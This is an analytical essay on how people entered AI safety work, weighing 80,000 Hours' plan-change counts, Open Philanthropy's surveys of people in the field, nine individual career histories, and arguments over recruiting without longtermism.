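By February 2014, 80,000 Hours had 206 responses to a survey of its users, and 63 respondents said the organisation had significantly changed their career plans and could explain how. 80,000 Hours (2014) knew of another 40 cases from other sources. About a third of the changes came from reading the website alone.

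Plan changes became 80,000 Hours' main measure of success. The organisation counts a plan change when someone tells it that its work led them to change their career plans and that they expect to do more good as a result. Staff then rate the change by how much good they think it adds compared with what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. The descriptions below come from an appendix to the organisation's review of 2018, and the totals run from 2013 to the end of 2018.

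| Rating | Typical case | Number recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging to give part of one's income to charity, or changing degree subject | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | 133 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or an Oxford institute | 20 |
| 1,000 | Similar to a 100, with about ten times the effect | 1 |

Staff added up the ratings as points to get a total. Suppose that in one year 30 people take a giving pledge, two start graduate school aiming at AI safety and one becomes an AI strategy researcher. The pledges count for 30 points, the graduate students for 20 and the researcher for 100, so one person out of 33 accounts for two-thirds of the 150 points. If one of the graduate students gets a research post three years later, staff raise that student's rating from 10 to 100 and add the extra 90 points to that later year's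 total.

More than half of the 1,713 points 80,000 Hours recorded in 2018 came from ten people. In 2017, nearly half of the points came from a single change rated 1,000. Staff also tried to estimate the size of donation that would do as much good as each change. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* valued the change rated 1,000 at $20 million, 36% of the value of everything the organisation had tracked since it began. Staff gave a range of $700,000 to $60 million, and thought they would have valued the change at about $3 million a year earlier.

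The points are therefore a poor guide to how many people changed career. They also reflect 80,000 Hours' own priorities, because a rating of 100 generally required someone to enter one of the organisation's "priority paths", which included AI safety research and AI policy. All 20 of the changes rated 100, and most of those rated 10, were in catastrophic risks or in "meta" work such as building up effective altruism. This is partly because of where people went and partly because of what staff were prepared to rate highly.

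### How many went into AI

The clearest figures are for 2017, when 80,000 Hours recorded 50 new career changes rated 10, up from 19 the year before. Technical AI safety was the largest area. 80,000 Hours said that, by the end of that year, more than 15 people were at graduate school aiming at technical safety research because of its work. Of those moving into AI policy and strategy, two already worked in government and three were at leading universities. Others took operations or management jobs at AI research organisations. For comparison, nine people worked at effective altruist organisations and four had switched to earning money to donate.

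Wiblin had estimated that the whole field had fewer than 100 people that year, so fifteen graduate students would be a large addition if most of them stayed. But 80,000 Hours estimated that, across all the career changes rated 10 that year, 30% of the people had not yet reached any real milestone, such as an offer from a graduate programme, and only 40% had started having an impact.

The number of people going into technical AI research fell in 2018 because 80,000 Hours had raised its standard for recommending the path. This is fairly good evidence that its advice influenced career choices, at least among people who had talked to an adviser.

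### Would they have gone anyway?

80,000 Hours relies on people's own reports that it made a difference for each plan change it counts, and people are not very good at knowing what they would have done otherwise. A student who reads the website in March and applies for a PhD in October may credit the website when a conversation in June decided it. Grateful users may also overstate its influence to be kind.

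80,000 Hours staff lowered the value they gave a career change to allow for the chance that it would have happened without them, either at the same time or a few years later. The reduction could be 80% or more, or 20% or less. Michael Page, who left the law and went on to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, thought that 80,000 Hours had got him into direct work about two years sooner. Another user, Caleb, was already committed to reducing existential risk when he asked for advice in 2017. The advice led him to move from New Zealand to Washington for a master's degree. 80,000 Hours counted both changes as successes, but it had little to do with Caleb's choice of problem.

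Dividing the credit is harder still. In 80,000 Hours' example, one group spends 49 hours helping Sally change career and another spends one. If she needed both groups' help to change, each can truthfully claim the whole benefit, so their claims add up to twice the actual benefit. If either group's help alone would have been enough, neither made a difference, so neither gets any credit. 80,000 Hours knew of this problem and had not found a better method.

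Double counting matters a lot here because most of the people who reported career changes had help from several places. In 2018, 36% of those reporting a change rated 10 had first found 80,000 Hours through the effective altruism community, more than through any other source. Student groups, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism could each count the same AI researcher, so adding up their totals would exaggerate what the movement achieved.

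A reader of the 2017 review raised a different objection in a comment on the 80,000 Hours announcement. The reader argued that jobs at the movement's main organisations attracted several good candidates. If 80,000 Hours helped one person get such a job, someone else missed out, so it contributed only the difference between the two candidates. 80,000 Hours replied that these organisations were so short of talent that they valued an extra recruit highly even after allowing for this. The reader still thought the employers usually had a decent selection of applicants. If the reader was right, the website could have changed who worked in AI safety much more than how many people did.

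80,000 Hours counted these career changes itself and used the figures to raise money, including just over $1 million at the end of 2017. It expected a third to a half of that to come from Open Philanthropy. When it asked users to fill in its impact survey, it said that staff and donors needed their stories to decide which programmes to continue. To check the value of the biggest changes, staff asked donors and researchers in the same community, who mostly shared the staff's view of AI. Outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise because much of the data contains personal details, as 80,000 Hours explained when it was raising funds again.

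The totals also depended on how hard staff looked for career changes. In 2018 they removed several prominent survey requests from the website. Responses fell from 6,680 to 3,909, and the number of changes rated 1 fell by 145. Staff thought they recorded fewer of these changes mainly because they had put less effort into finding them.

However, 80,000 Hours also published much that could hurt its fundraising. It downgraded nine changes that hadn't worked out and recorded five cases in which it thought it had made someone's career worse or caused harm. It admitted that its programmes "could easily be much less cost-effective" than it believed, and noted that people put off by its articles rarely write in to say so. The count looks like an honest attempt by people who wanted a high number. I would put much more trust in it as evidence that dozens of careers changed than in any of the dollar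 values.

### Newer figures

80,000 Hours dropped the points system in 2019. One replacement was the "discounted, impact-adjusted peak year". A commenter on *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review* describes it as roughly what a promising person, such as a postdoc working on a top problem at a leading university, would contribute in one year at the height of their career. 80,000 Hours (2021) also reported simpler counts in its review of 2020, with 11 net new "top plan changes" and 188 that met a set of fixed criteria. These counts can't be added to the older totals because the definitions differ.

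80,000 Hours (2023) reported that podcast listening doubled and advising calls tripled between 2020 and 2022. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 has tables of website visits, calls and clicks. The review names five people whose stories the organisation had added to its site, but gives no total for plan changes. 80,000 Hours warned that this review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because problems take longer to write about clearly.

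80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found a job, grant or other position through its job board in 2024, and thought the true number might be up to three times higher. The board covered many causes, so only some of these positions were in AI.

The best evidence that 80,000 Hours makes a difference comes from a smaller programme that sends employers lists of candidates, mainly for jobs in AI safety and governance. From 2023 to mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements that a search had influenced to some degree. In 15 cases in 2025, the employer hired someone who had not applied and whom it was not otherwise considering. Employers can check whether they were already considering someone much more easily than students can say what they would have done without 80,000 Hours' website.

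According to the review, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media adverts and sponsored YouTube videos, then found that they weren't attracting promising users as cheaply as it had hoped. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

### What users gave as their reasons

In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its users which problems they considered most pressing and let them choose as many as they liked. AI safety and policy came first (59%), followed by existential risk (57%), climate change (49%), poverty and health (47%), and longtermism (42%).

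At least 17% of respondents must therefore have chosen AI without choosing longtermism, which is more than a quarter of everyone who chose AI. But longtermism is a moral view, not a problem, so a committed longtermist might have left it unticked and ticked AI and pandemics instead. Someone else might have ticked it out of general goodwill towards the future.

The respondents were also far from typical. 80,000 Hours advertised the survey in its newsletter and podcast and on social media, but it also emailed people it had advised and people it knew it had helped into jobs. Team leads sent personal messages to users their programmes had affected. Given this recruitment, it is unsurprising that 61% named 80,000 Hours as the biggest influence on their careers. Another question also produced a figure of 61%, the share who had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours,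 so the website was a later step on the route for most respondents.

The plan-change records give a few hints about why people changed careers. Habiba Islam had followed effective altruism for years while working as a consultant. In 2018 she decided she was happy to work on improving the long-run future, after talking to 80,000 Hours and listening to its podcast, especially an interview with Toby Ord on the subject. She took a job supporting two Oxford research institutes. Her path is close to the one the recruitment claim describes, although her job was in administration and the institutes studied much more than AI.

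More than half of the recruits to technical AI safety in 2017 had much the same story, according to 80,000 Hours. They were in their early to mid-twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and knew about effective altruism but weren't active in it. They read the website's material on AI safety, found it more concrete about next steps than anything else available, decided they might be suited to the work, and applied for advice. This account doesn't mention future generations, though people who already knew about effective altruism may have come across the idea before.

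Some of them had come from Wiblin's AI profile, which made no appeal to future generations and ended by offering to help readers who wanted to work in AI safety. The profile had about 3,000 visitors a month and produced one or two excellent candidates for advice.

80,000 Hours asked people what had mattered most in changing their plans, but people chose services, such as reading, advice or an event. Of 39 people with changes rated 10 in 2018, 21 chose reading the website's research. Of 13 people with changes rated 100, only two chose reading, while five chose one-to-one advice and four chose talking to someone in the community. Even those who chose reading could have meant an article on longtermism, the AI profile, or a guide to getting into a machine-learning PhD.

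## The funder's surveys of people in the field, and individual career histories

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers. It surveyed fewer people than 80,000 Hours had, but asked them much longer questions. 80,000 Hours had asked people only which of its services changed their plans, whereas Open Philanthropy's respondents could name a philosopher, a student group, a friend or a parent.

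### Who took the 2020 survey

Eli Rose, who worked on Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy, ran the first survey with her between September and November 2020. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways*, the first of seven posts on the results, that they wanted to learn which programmes had helped people into longtermist work so that they could make better grants.

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 replied. It offered each of them $200 and told them to allow two hours. Rose later guessed that three hours was more typical.

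Rose and Zabel asked advisers in fields such as AI safety research and biosecurity to suggest people to survey, and nobody could volunteer. The advisers were to suggest people who did longtermist work or were interested in it, and whose careers the advisers expected to do an unusual amount of good. As a rough test of this, the advisers considered whether they would give up a one-off donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being magically barred from the field. Rose and Zabel also wanted people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017, and who knew effective altruism, or someone in it, well enough not to find the questions odd.

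Because Rose and Zabel looked for people interested in longtermist work, their sample can't show what share of the AI safety field is longtermist. A machine-learning researcher who took up safety work because the technical problems were interesting, and who had never met an effective altruist, would have been very unlikely to get an invitation to the survey. The sample also extends well beyond AI. Some respondents worked on pandemics or on building up effective altruism, and many were young and undecided.

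Rose (2021) reported in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and that 39% had a doctorate or were working on one. Respondents were also much more involved in effective altruism than the people who answered the open EA Survey that year.

Rose wanted to capture recent influences and only partly succeeded. The typical respondent first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, at age 20, and then took two to four years to come to the advisers' attention. Rose thought most of the influences people described dated from 2015 to 2018, before Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020 and before most of 80,000 Hours' openly longtermist writing.

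### How Rose scored the answers

The questionnaire began with open questions. Respondents listed anything from their teens or adult lives that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar abilities and backgrounds. They then picked the four things that had mattered most, making 867 choices in total.

Respondents later rated a list of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the matching answers about harm were worth -1, -3 and -10. Respondents could use each of the extreme answers only three times. Rose added up each item's points and calculated its share of the total.

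Rose also calculated a version that multiplied each respondent's points by a group of advisers' estimate of how much good that person's career would do from a longtermist perspective. Most of these weights were under 100, but a few were much larger.

Suppose three people rate 80,000 Hours as "helped a lot", "helped" and "slightly hindered", and all three say that Singer's writing "helped". Before weighting, 80,000 Hours has 12 points and Singer has 9. If the first person has a weight of 50 because the advisers rate their career highly, and the other two have a weight of 10 each, that one person widens 80,000 Hours' lead to 520 points against 210.

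Something like this happened with OpenAI, which scored much better with the weights than without them. Its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

Open Philanthropy compared four measures. Besides the points, Rose counted how often an item appeared among people's top three from the list of 34, among their top four influences of any kind, and anywhere in their open answers. Rose recommended weighting the four measures about equally, since each had faults and none was clearly the best.

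The results depended on how Rose asked the question. In the weighted scores, local and student groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when people answered freely, but fourth or seventh when they worked from the list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when people worked from the list and 13th or 15th when they answered freely. Rose suspected that some people who were asked "did this organisation help you?" answered according to whether they liked the organisation. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy would see their names, and some may have hoped for a future grant from it.

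Rose checked 50 people's answers in detail and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves. They named one organisation or author among the most important influences in their lives, then a few pages later put a different one above it.

### What the respondents credited

Organisations received 60% to 70% of the points for the 34 items, writings 20% to 30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10% to 20%. When Rose used the open question and included individual people whom respondents had met, the split was roughly 40% for organisations, 30% for those people, 15% for writings and 10% for groups and platforms. In the open EA Survey of the same year, Rethink Priorities reported that personal contact was the only factor to influence a majority of respondents.

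Seven items did well on most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. FHI was the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. No item received more than a tenth of the points. The top item received about 40 times as many points as the bottom one, a smaller gap than Rose had expected.

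These categories are a poor guide to whether arguments or institutions had more influence on people. FHI counts as an organisation, though much of its work was philosophy. Someone who learned about longtermism just by reading an article on the 80,000 Hours website would also add to the share for organisations. So the low share for writings doesn't show that written arguments mattered little.

More surprisingly, only 45% to 50% of the 867 choices had any clear connection with effective altruism or related ideas, even though the respondents had close ties to the movement and were answering a funder that obviously wanted to hear about it. The other choices included things like a supportive family or an open-minded temperament.

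Open Philanthropy also asked how people first came across these ideas. Friends, partners and relatives were the most common source, at about a quarter, and no single person had introduced more than two respondents. Four people found 80,000 Hours by searching online for something like "impactful careers". School and university classes introduced about 4%, and Bostrom's work introduced fewer, which Rose hadn't expected.

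Yet Bostrom's writing was among the strongest influences overall. Most of the people he influenced had probably arrived some other way and read him later. This is some of the best evidence in either survey that friends, groups and websites led people to the philosophy.

### Four universities

Respondents named 66 local groups. According to Rose, university groups received 64% of the points for all groups, or 76% with the weights. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%, or 53% with the weights.

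That is a share of the credit for groups alone. Groups and discussion platforms together received at most a fifth of the points for the 34 items, so the four universities account for at most about a tenth of those points.

The four groups had also been running much longer than some of the other groups, which began in 2016 or later. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that organising had made them more involved. But a student who sets up a group on existential risk already cares about the subject, so it is hard to know how much difference the group made.

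It would help to know how many people reached the field from universities where the group was weak, and Rose's figures allow a rough comparison. Of the respondents, 7% had been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 8% at Oxford and 8% at Cambridge. But MIT has about 4,500 undergraduates, and Oxford and Cambridge have about 12,000 each, so an MIT student was about twice as likely to end up in the survey. Yale's rate was close to MIT's, and Harvard's and Stanford's were close to Oxford's.

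The four universities with the most influential groups produced respondents at about half the rate of MIT and Yale, and Rose named MIT as a place where a group could probably achieve much more. If the groups were the main reason students entered the field, we would expect the opposite.

There are other explanations. MIT students are more technical, which suits AI safety, and some may have gone to meetings at nearby Harvard. The MIT figure is also only about 15 people. Still, that figure is a reason to doubt that the groups deserve as much credit as their members give them.

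### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 people, including staff at AI companies, researchers, policy specialists and some promising people early in their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives the main results. Asya Bergal works on the team that ran both surveys, and she wrote the article to persuade more people to work on recruitment and training.

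Respondents again listed their four most important influences without seeing any suggestions. Bergal sorted the common answers into categories by hand, and these are the ones that matter most here:

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
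| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| Global Priorities Institute | 5 | 2% |

The Global Priorities Institute was another Oxford research centre, where philosophers and economists worked on longtermism among other subjects.

Bergal reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey as evidence that recruitment works, giving the figure as "over 60%". 80,000 Hours came second in that survey, gets money from the funder that ran it, and thanks Bergal for comments on a draft of the article. The figure may well be right, but the survey and the article together provide only one piece of evidence for it.

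Bergal is frank about the weaknesses. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the same organisations whose influence it was measuring. If university groups supply many of the names, the results will favour those groups. Respondents may also have thought of programmes Open Philanthropy funded because it was the one asking. Her team tries to correct for these problems in its own work, but it published the raw percentages.

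The answers mostly concern influences from 2020 to 2022, so the survey missed nearly everyone who became interested in AI safety after ChatGPT came out. The two surveys also reached different people, so differences between their results are weak evidence of any trend.

The funder's description of these people changed too. Rose called the 2020 respondents people in longtermist work, while Bergal describes both surveys as covering work on global catastrophic risks. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, staff said that nobody needs a longtermist outlook to work on risks from AI. Some of the 329 people may never have had a longtermist outlook.

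### Counting the philosophers

MacAskill, Bostrom, Ord and the Global Priorities Institute received 46 mentions between them. These came from between 17 and 46 people, or 5% to 14% of respondents, depending on how often the same person named more than one of them.

University groups and 80,000 Hours received 148 mentions, more than three times as many. Between 25% and 45% of respondents named at least one of the two.

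It isn't obvious who belongs in the count of longtermist influences. MacAskill's earlier book, *Doing Good Better*, is about giving and careers in general, and he didn't publish his main book on longtermism until August 2022, near the end of the period the survey covers. Without him the count falls to 29. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is more about what very capable AI might do than about how much future people matter. Leaving him out as well reduces the count to 17. Adding FHI to the original list raises the count to 55, still little more than a third of the mentions for university groups and 80,000 Hours.

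Yudkowsky alone received more mentions than Bostrom, Ord and the Global Priorities Institute together. He is best known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone alive, which can alarm someone who has no view about future generations. Other readers first knew him for his essays on how to think clearly. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey found that items from his circle of writers and organisations, usually called rationalist, drew more negative reactions than other items, even when their overall influence was strong.

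This comparison leaves out most of the answers. If each of the 329 people named four influences, they gave about 1,300 answers, and Bergal's full table covers about a third of them. The rest were too personal or too rare to list, and Bergal gives "my partner" and "inherent curiosity" as examples. They could also include a philosophy teacher or a single essay.

### People, programmes and the arguments they passed on

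One explanation for these results is that people and programmes did the recruiting and the philosophy contributed little. A student might join a group to meet people, make friends who plan to work on AI, hear about an internship and stay. If so, the group could have taught something else with the same result, as long as it introduced its members to the same people.

But the philosophy could also have reached people through the programmes. Someone who first heard the longtermist argument in a reading course would probably credit the group that ran it, and someone who read it on the 80,000 Hours website would credit 80,000 Hours. Neither would necessarily name Toby Ord, so the survey would undercount the philosophy's influence.

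The undercount would have to be fairly large for longtermist arguments to draw level. They would need to be the real reason behind 51 of the 148 mentions of university groups and 80,000 Hours, or about one in three. That is possible, given what the groups taught and the website published in those years, but the published answers don't show what people got from either.

The way the surveys sorted answers also made ideas less likely to be counted. Nearly every row in Bergal's table is an author, an organisation or a programme. In 2020, Rose left answers such as "conversations about AI" out of the detailed count unless they named a particular person. An answer saying that the respondent had become convinced that future people matter would also have been left out. About 11% of all the choices in 2020 were plainly connected with effective altruism but too general to assign to anyone.

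The answers from people who did credit reading are more informative. Bergal's full table lists six individual writers, who received 101 mentions in total. MacAskill, Bostrom and Ord account for 41 of these, or 24 without MacAskill. Longtermist philosophers therefore received between about a quarter and two-fifths of the mentions, which is too large a share to dismiss, but most of the credit went to other writers.

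This, together with the finding that people usually discovered Bostrom after they had joined, makes some undercounting very likely. It is less likely that most of the influence went uncounted, because respondents put so much emphasis on people they had met. Conversations can pass on arguments, but they can also give someone a job lead or the feeling that people like them do this work, and the career histories contain many examples of both.

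### Nine careers

Bergal could not publish what people had written in the survey, so she asked some people in the field how they had entered it. Her article contains nine accounts, one written by Neel Nanda about himself and eight summarised by the AI model Claude. Bergal lightly edited the summaries and printed them alongside quotations about what had mattered most.

She chose people who had started within about the last five years and whose work she considered valuable, and she admits to some cherry-picking. Two of the nine work for the funder, and two more work for 80,000 Hours and MATS (an AI safety research training programme), both of which it funds.

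The table sorts them by the first contact that each account mentions.

| Person | Work | First contact | Influences they stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Nadeau | Grantmaker, Coefficient Giving | AI itself: decided at school that human-level AI would come in his lifetime | A 2022 workshop; meeting Harvard's AI safety community |
| Adam Kaufman | Researcher, Redwood Research | AI itself: thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening | Harvard's AI safety group; a conversation at a retreat |
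| Rachel Weinberg | Founder of The Curve, an AI conference | Effective altruism, through friends at school | Those friends; helping to run an earlier conference |
| Catherine Brewer | Grantmaker, Coefficient Giving | Effective altruism: found 80,000 Hours while searching for career advice | Friends at Oxford; a summer fellowship in AI governance |
| Aric Floyd | Video host, 80,000 Hours | Effective altruism: found GiveWell while searching for effective charities | Personal invitations; a 2022 workshop on AI risk |
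| Marius Hobbhahn | Head of Apollo Research | A book: somebody gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university | People already worried about AI; grants; MATS |
| Gabriel Wu | Researcher, OpenAI | A book: received *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard | Older students who encouraged him; a visit to a research centre |
| Neel Nanda | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Rationalist writing: a Harry Potter novel by Yudkowsky, at 14 | A call with 80,000 Hours; a year of internships |
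| Ryan Kidd | Director of MATS | Rationalist writing: the same novel, at school | A university group; *The Precipice* |

Three of the nine came in through effective altruism, two through AI itself, two through a book and two through rationalist writing. Hobbhahn started with *Superintelligence*, which is mostly about AI, so that case could be counted under AI instead. That would leave Wu as the only one who started with a clearly longtermist book.

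None of the accounts mentions future generations. Longtermism comes up only in the name of the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave Hobbhahn a grant in 2022 to do safety research alongside his PhD. He recalled that the grant settled his doubts about whether the work was financially responsible and showed him that somebody thought he was good enough to bet on.

Kidd's history most closely matches the path in the recruitment claim. He was doing a physics PhD in Queensland and helping to run the university's effective altruism group. His interest moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI after he read *The Precipice*. He ranked the group first and the book second among the things that mattered most. He said the book convinced him that AI was "the most pressing x-risk" and that he should work on it straight away.

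Ord's longtermist book clearly changed what Kidd worked on. But Kidd already cared about catastrophes when he opened it, and he remembers taking from it a comparison between risks. Ord argues both that the future matters enormously and that AI is the largest threat to it. Kidd's account doesn't show whether the first argument influenced him in any way that the second alone would not have.

Wu also had a copy of *The Precipice*, and joined seven to ten students who met every week in a Harvard dining hall to talk about existential risk. When he described what had mattered most, he talked about older students who pushed him to apply for things, which felt as if "they believed in me", and didn't mention the book. Someone had given a book to each of Wu and Hobbhahn, so even the two who started with reading did so because of another person.

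The recruitment claim fits Nadeau and Kaufman least well, since both took the danger seriously before they met anyone who worked on it. Nadeau hadn't known that anyone did. At a workshop, someone offered him a job as a teaching assistant on a machine-learning course and gave him three weeks to learn the material. He had expected to spend three days in the San Francisco area but stayed for six weeks. Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard, whose members he called "extremely cool", and became more worried as language models improved.

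Nanda expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was rather weird and vague. The call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he was being too much of a perfectionist, and that he didn't need to be sure he wanted to spend his life on AI safety before he tried it. His adviser also put him in touch with researchers, some of whom he already knew but had not dared to contact. He nearly accepted a full-time job at a trading firm but chose a year of internships instead.

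Brewer's history is harder to classify. She came to effective altruism first, but friends in the Oxford group got her interested in AI after she had argued with them about it at length. She guessed that having them around made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner, which is too short a time to give the recruitment claim much support. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker whom Bergal quotes, thought he would probably have gone into AI governance anyway, though a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster.

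Memory could distort these accounts in either direction. In 2020, respondents said they wished they had discovered effective altruism at an average age of 16. Open Philanthropy warned that people may remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to effective altruism's ideas than they were, which would lead them to exaggerate the part that ideas played. Someone describing their career in 2026, when people in the field talk much less about longtermism, might instead leave out an argument that had moved them at 19. A chance meeting is also easier to remember than a gradual change of mind.

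Everyone in these accounts also stayed in the field. As Rose pointed out about the 2020 survey, data of this kind contain little information about people who started towards the field and then turned away, or who might have joined under other conditions. Neither survey would include a student who heard the longtermist argument, found it absurd and went into medicine, or one who accepted it completely but couldn't find a job. Without data on such people, there is no way to work out how often the argument succeeded.

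The routes into AI safety have also changed since most of these people started. Bergal thinks many more of those doing important work in the field came to it through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often discover it directly.

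## Recruiting for AI safety without longtermism

In early 2022, when many newcomers to AI safety still came from effective altruism, some effective altruists began to argue that recruiters should leave out longtermism. They disagreed about whether this would attract enough people and what those people would do once they joined. Since then, researchers have tested how people respond to different messages, and courses that teach only AI safety have enrolled thousands.

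### A shorter pitch

In February 2022, Nanda argued in *Post 45* of his blog that two factual claims were enough to justify most of what the movement wanted people to do. The claims were that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. He thought his own doubts about longtermism made almost no difference to what he should do.

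Nanda called both claims "really weird" and expected newcomers to doubt them. He therefore dropped everything else, since each further claim gives listeners another reason to reject the argument. If each listener has a 70% chance of accepting each step, a two-step argument persuades about half of them, and a four-step argument persuades about a quarter.

Nanda's own pitch started with people who had changed the world, such as Norman Borlaug, whose high-yield wheat probably saved more than 250 million lives. He then asked which new technologies might matter as much, and named AI and synthetic biology. A commenter on the forum copy, *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk*, objected that such a pitch left out the many effective altruists who worked on other problems. Nanda thought the criticism fair, but replied that most people who wrote pitches and course curricula were longtermists, who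 already designed them to bring people into the work they favoured.

The two claims may have justified Nanda's career, but he also admitted that much of his motivation came from intellectual satisfaction and from spending time with effective altruists, who made AI safety feel high-status.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case that April in *Long termism vs existential risk*. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2052. Anyone under about 50 might therefore die because of it, along with everyone they knew. Alexander thought this would move people more than asking how much they valued their descendants in the year 30,000.

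Alexander also looked for cases where longtermism would change someone's choice. If living in poverty is a tenth as bad as dying, then lifting a billion people out of poverty is worth 100 million lives, and so is removing a 1% risk of a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. Someone who ignores future generations has no preference between the two, while a longtermist would much rather remove the risk of war. But nobody has a sure way to lift a billion people out of poverty, and Alexander thought that real choices would rarely divide the two groups.

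MacAskill replied that he wanted to promote both ideas and see which caught on, though he leaned towards longtermism because it was closer to what he believed. He worried most about recruiting people to a means when the recruiter cares about an end. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s, for example, taught their movement to hate one of the best sources of clean energy. If AI progress slowed down, people who had joined out of fear of AI might leave for something unrelated. Others might decide that safe AI would benefit people alive today so enormously that the risk was worth taking, and try to speed up AI progress.

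The last worry is reasonable. In a later discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that advanced AI could make the lives of people already alive more than a thousand times better. He thought this gave people who care only about the living a strong reason to prevent catastrophe. But he also found it plausible that, on some such views, speeding up AI would do more good than making it safer.

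### Zabel's argument

Zabel wrote the first version of her post in July 2022 as a memo for a retreat. She published it the following June, with notes in square brackets on what had changed.

She began by describing how people like her had entered the field. Many had come to effective altruism first, because they cared about others and liked careful reasoning. They then encountered arguments about the far future and settled on existential risk. Recruiters had led newcomers along the same path, and it had worked for many of them.

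Zabel suspected, though she had seen only hints of it, that this path also turned away useful people. Effective altruism requires people to set aside the causes that move them and decide based on numbers, and longtermism requires them to care about beings in the very distant future who are nothing like them. Someone could be excellent at AI safety and still find both ideas too philosophical.

The people who had taken the longtermist route into AI safety were mostly worried about dangers they expected soon. Zabel thought that anyone who believed existential risks were large and imminent would want to prevent them, whatever they thought of longtermism. Recruiters were therefore asking newcomers to accept a demanding philosophy that was no longer needed to justify working on these risks.

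Zabel proposed a reversal test to check whether this approach was more than habit. She imagined everyone working on existential risk waking up with no memory of how they had got there, and then being shown the evidence that the danger was close. She thought they would find it far too complicated to recruit others by teaching them effective altruism and then longtermism. Instead, they would just try to convince people that the risk was real, and that they and their families might die.

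The test is good at exposing habits, but it also discards evidence, because people with no memories would not know that the old route had worked. Zabel partly made up for this by giving what she considered the strongest argument against her view, which was that she knew relatively few people working full time on AI or biological risks who had come to the work through the risk argument alone. In 2023 she added that this had been more true the year before.

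We would expect few such recruits if few recruiters had tried. If 19 out of 20 recruiting conversations began with effective altruism and both approaches worked equally well, 19 out of 20 recruits would come through effective altruism. But Zabel also wrote that the movement's share of the field surprised her even after she allowed for how much recruiting it had done. That is some evidence that recruiting through effective altruism worked better per attempt. However, Zabel made grants for the movement's own recruiting, so she would have met more of its recruits than anyone else's.

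Her observation also concerns effective altruism and longtermism together. Some of the people she had in mind may have joined because they wanted to do good carefully and with others, then moved to AI without concern for the far future influencing them much. They would count as a success for the old route but not for longtermism.

Zabel suggested moving a medium-sized share of effort for a few years into courses, events and groups that began with existential risk or AI, while keeping the longtermist route open.

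### What recruiters might lose

Several people who replied to Zabel worried more about what recruits would do later than about how many there would be. Jelle Donders argued that an effective altruist will take existential risk seriously for as long as it is a top priority, but that someone recruited to existential risk has no particular reason to notice when another problem becomes more important. Another commenter suggested that if the movement had stopped explaining its principles in the early 2010s and simply told people that good charities were a huge opportunity, it might have taken much longer to notice AI.

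Willingness to switch problems when the evidence changes matters a great deal in a movement whose members want to keep revising their priorities, but less in a research field. A cancer laboratory can do good work even if not all of its staff would leave to work on malaria when the estimates changed, as long as somebody else is comparing the problems.

Nick Laing doubted that people would stay. He thought religions and the civil rights movement had lasted because they had rich philosophies behind them. He expected that plenty of people would agree that extinction was bad, but that few would devote their lives to preventing it without a deeper set of beliefs. He suggested that someone test this by starting a group on existential risk without drawing on effective altruists.

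Vanessa, a commenter who works on technical AI safety, had made reducing the risk from AI her life's mission, although she was not a longtermist and wasn't sure she was an effective altruist. She said her main reason was that otherwise "we are all going to die". She was also happy to work with people who didn't care about AI risk and just found the mathematics interesting.

Leaving longtermism out could also change which work people do. Barnes (2023), in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, pointed out that people who just want to prevent catastrophes have little reason to give extinction special weight, or to ask what the survivors' future will be like. If humanity survives but achieves only 1% of what it could, a longtermist will think almost everything is still at stake. Barnes expected priorities research, institutional reform and other slow work to lose out.

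Barnes also thought that someone who gives moral weight only to people and animals alive today could probably do more good by helping farmed animals than by trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. The recalculation of 80,000 Hours' scores gives this some support. If Barnes is right, recruiters who switch to the shorter pitch are using an argument that would lead an impartial listener to work on farmed animals instead. But most people are not impartial, and as Vanessa answered, a disaster that kills nearly everyone would also kill nearly everyone in whatever group a person cares about.

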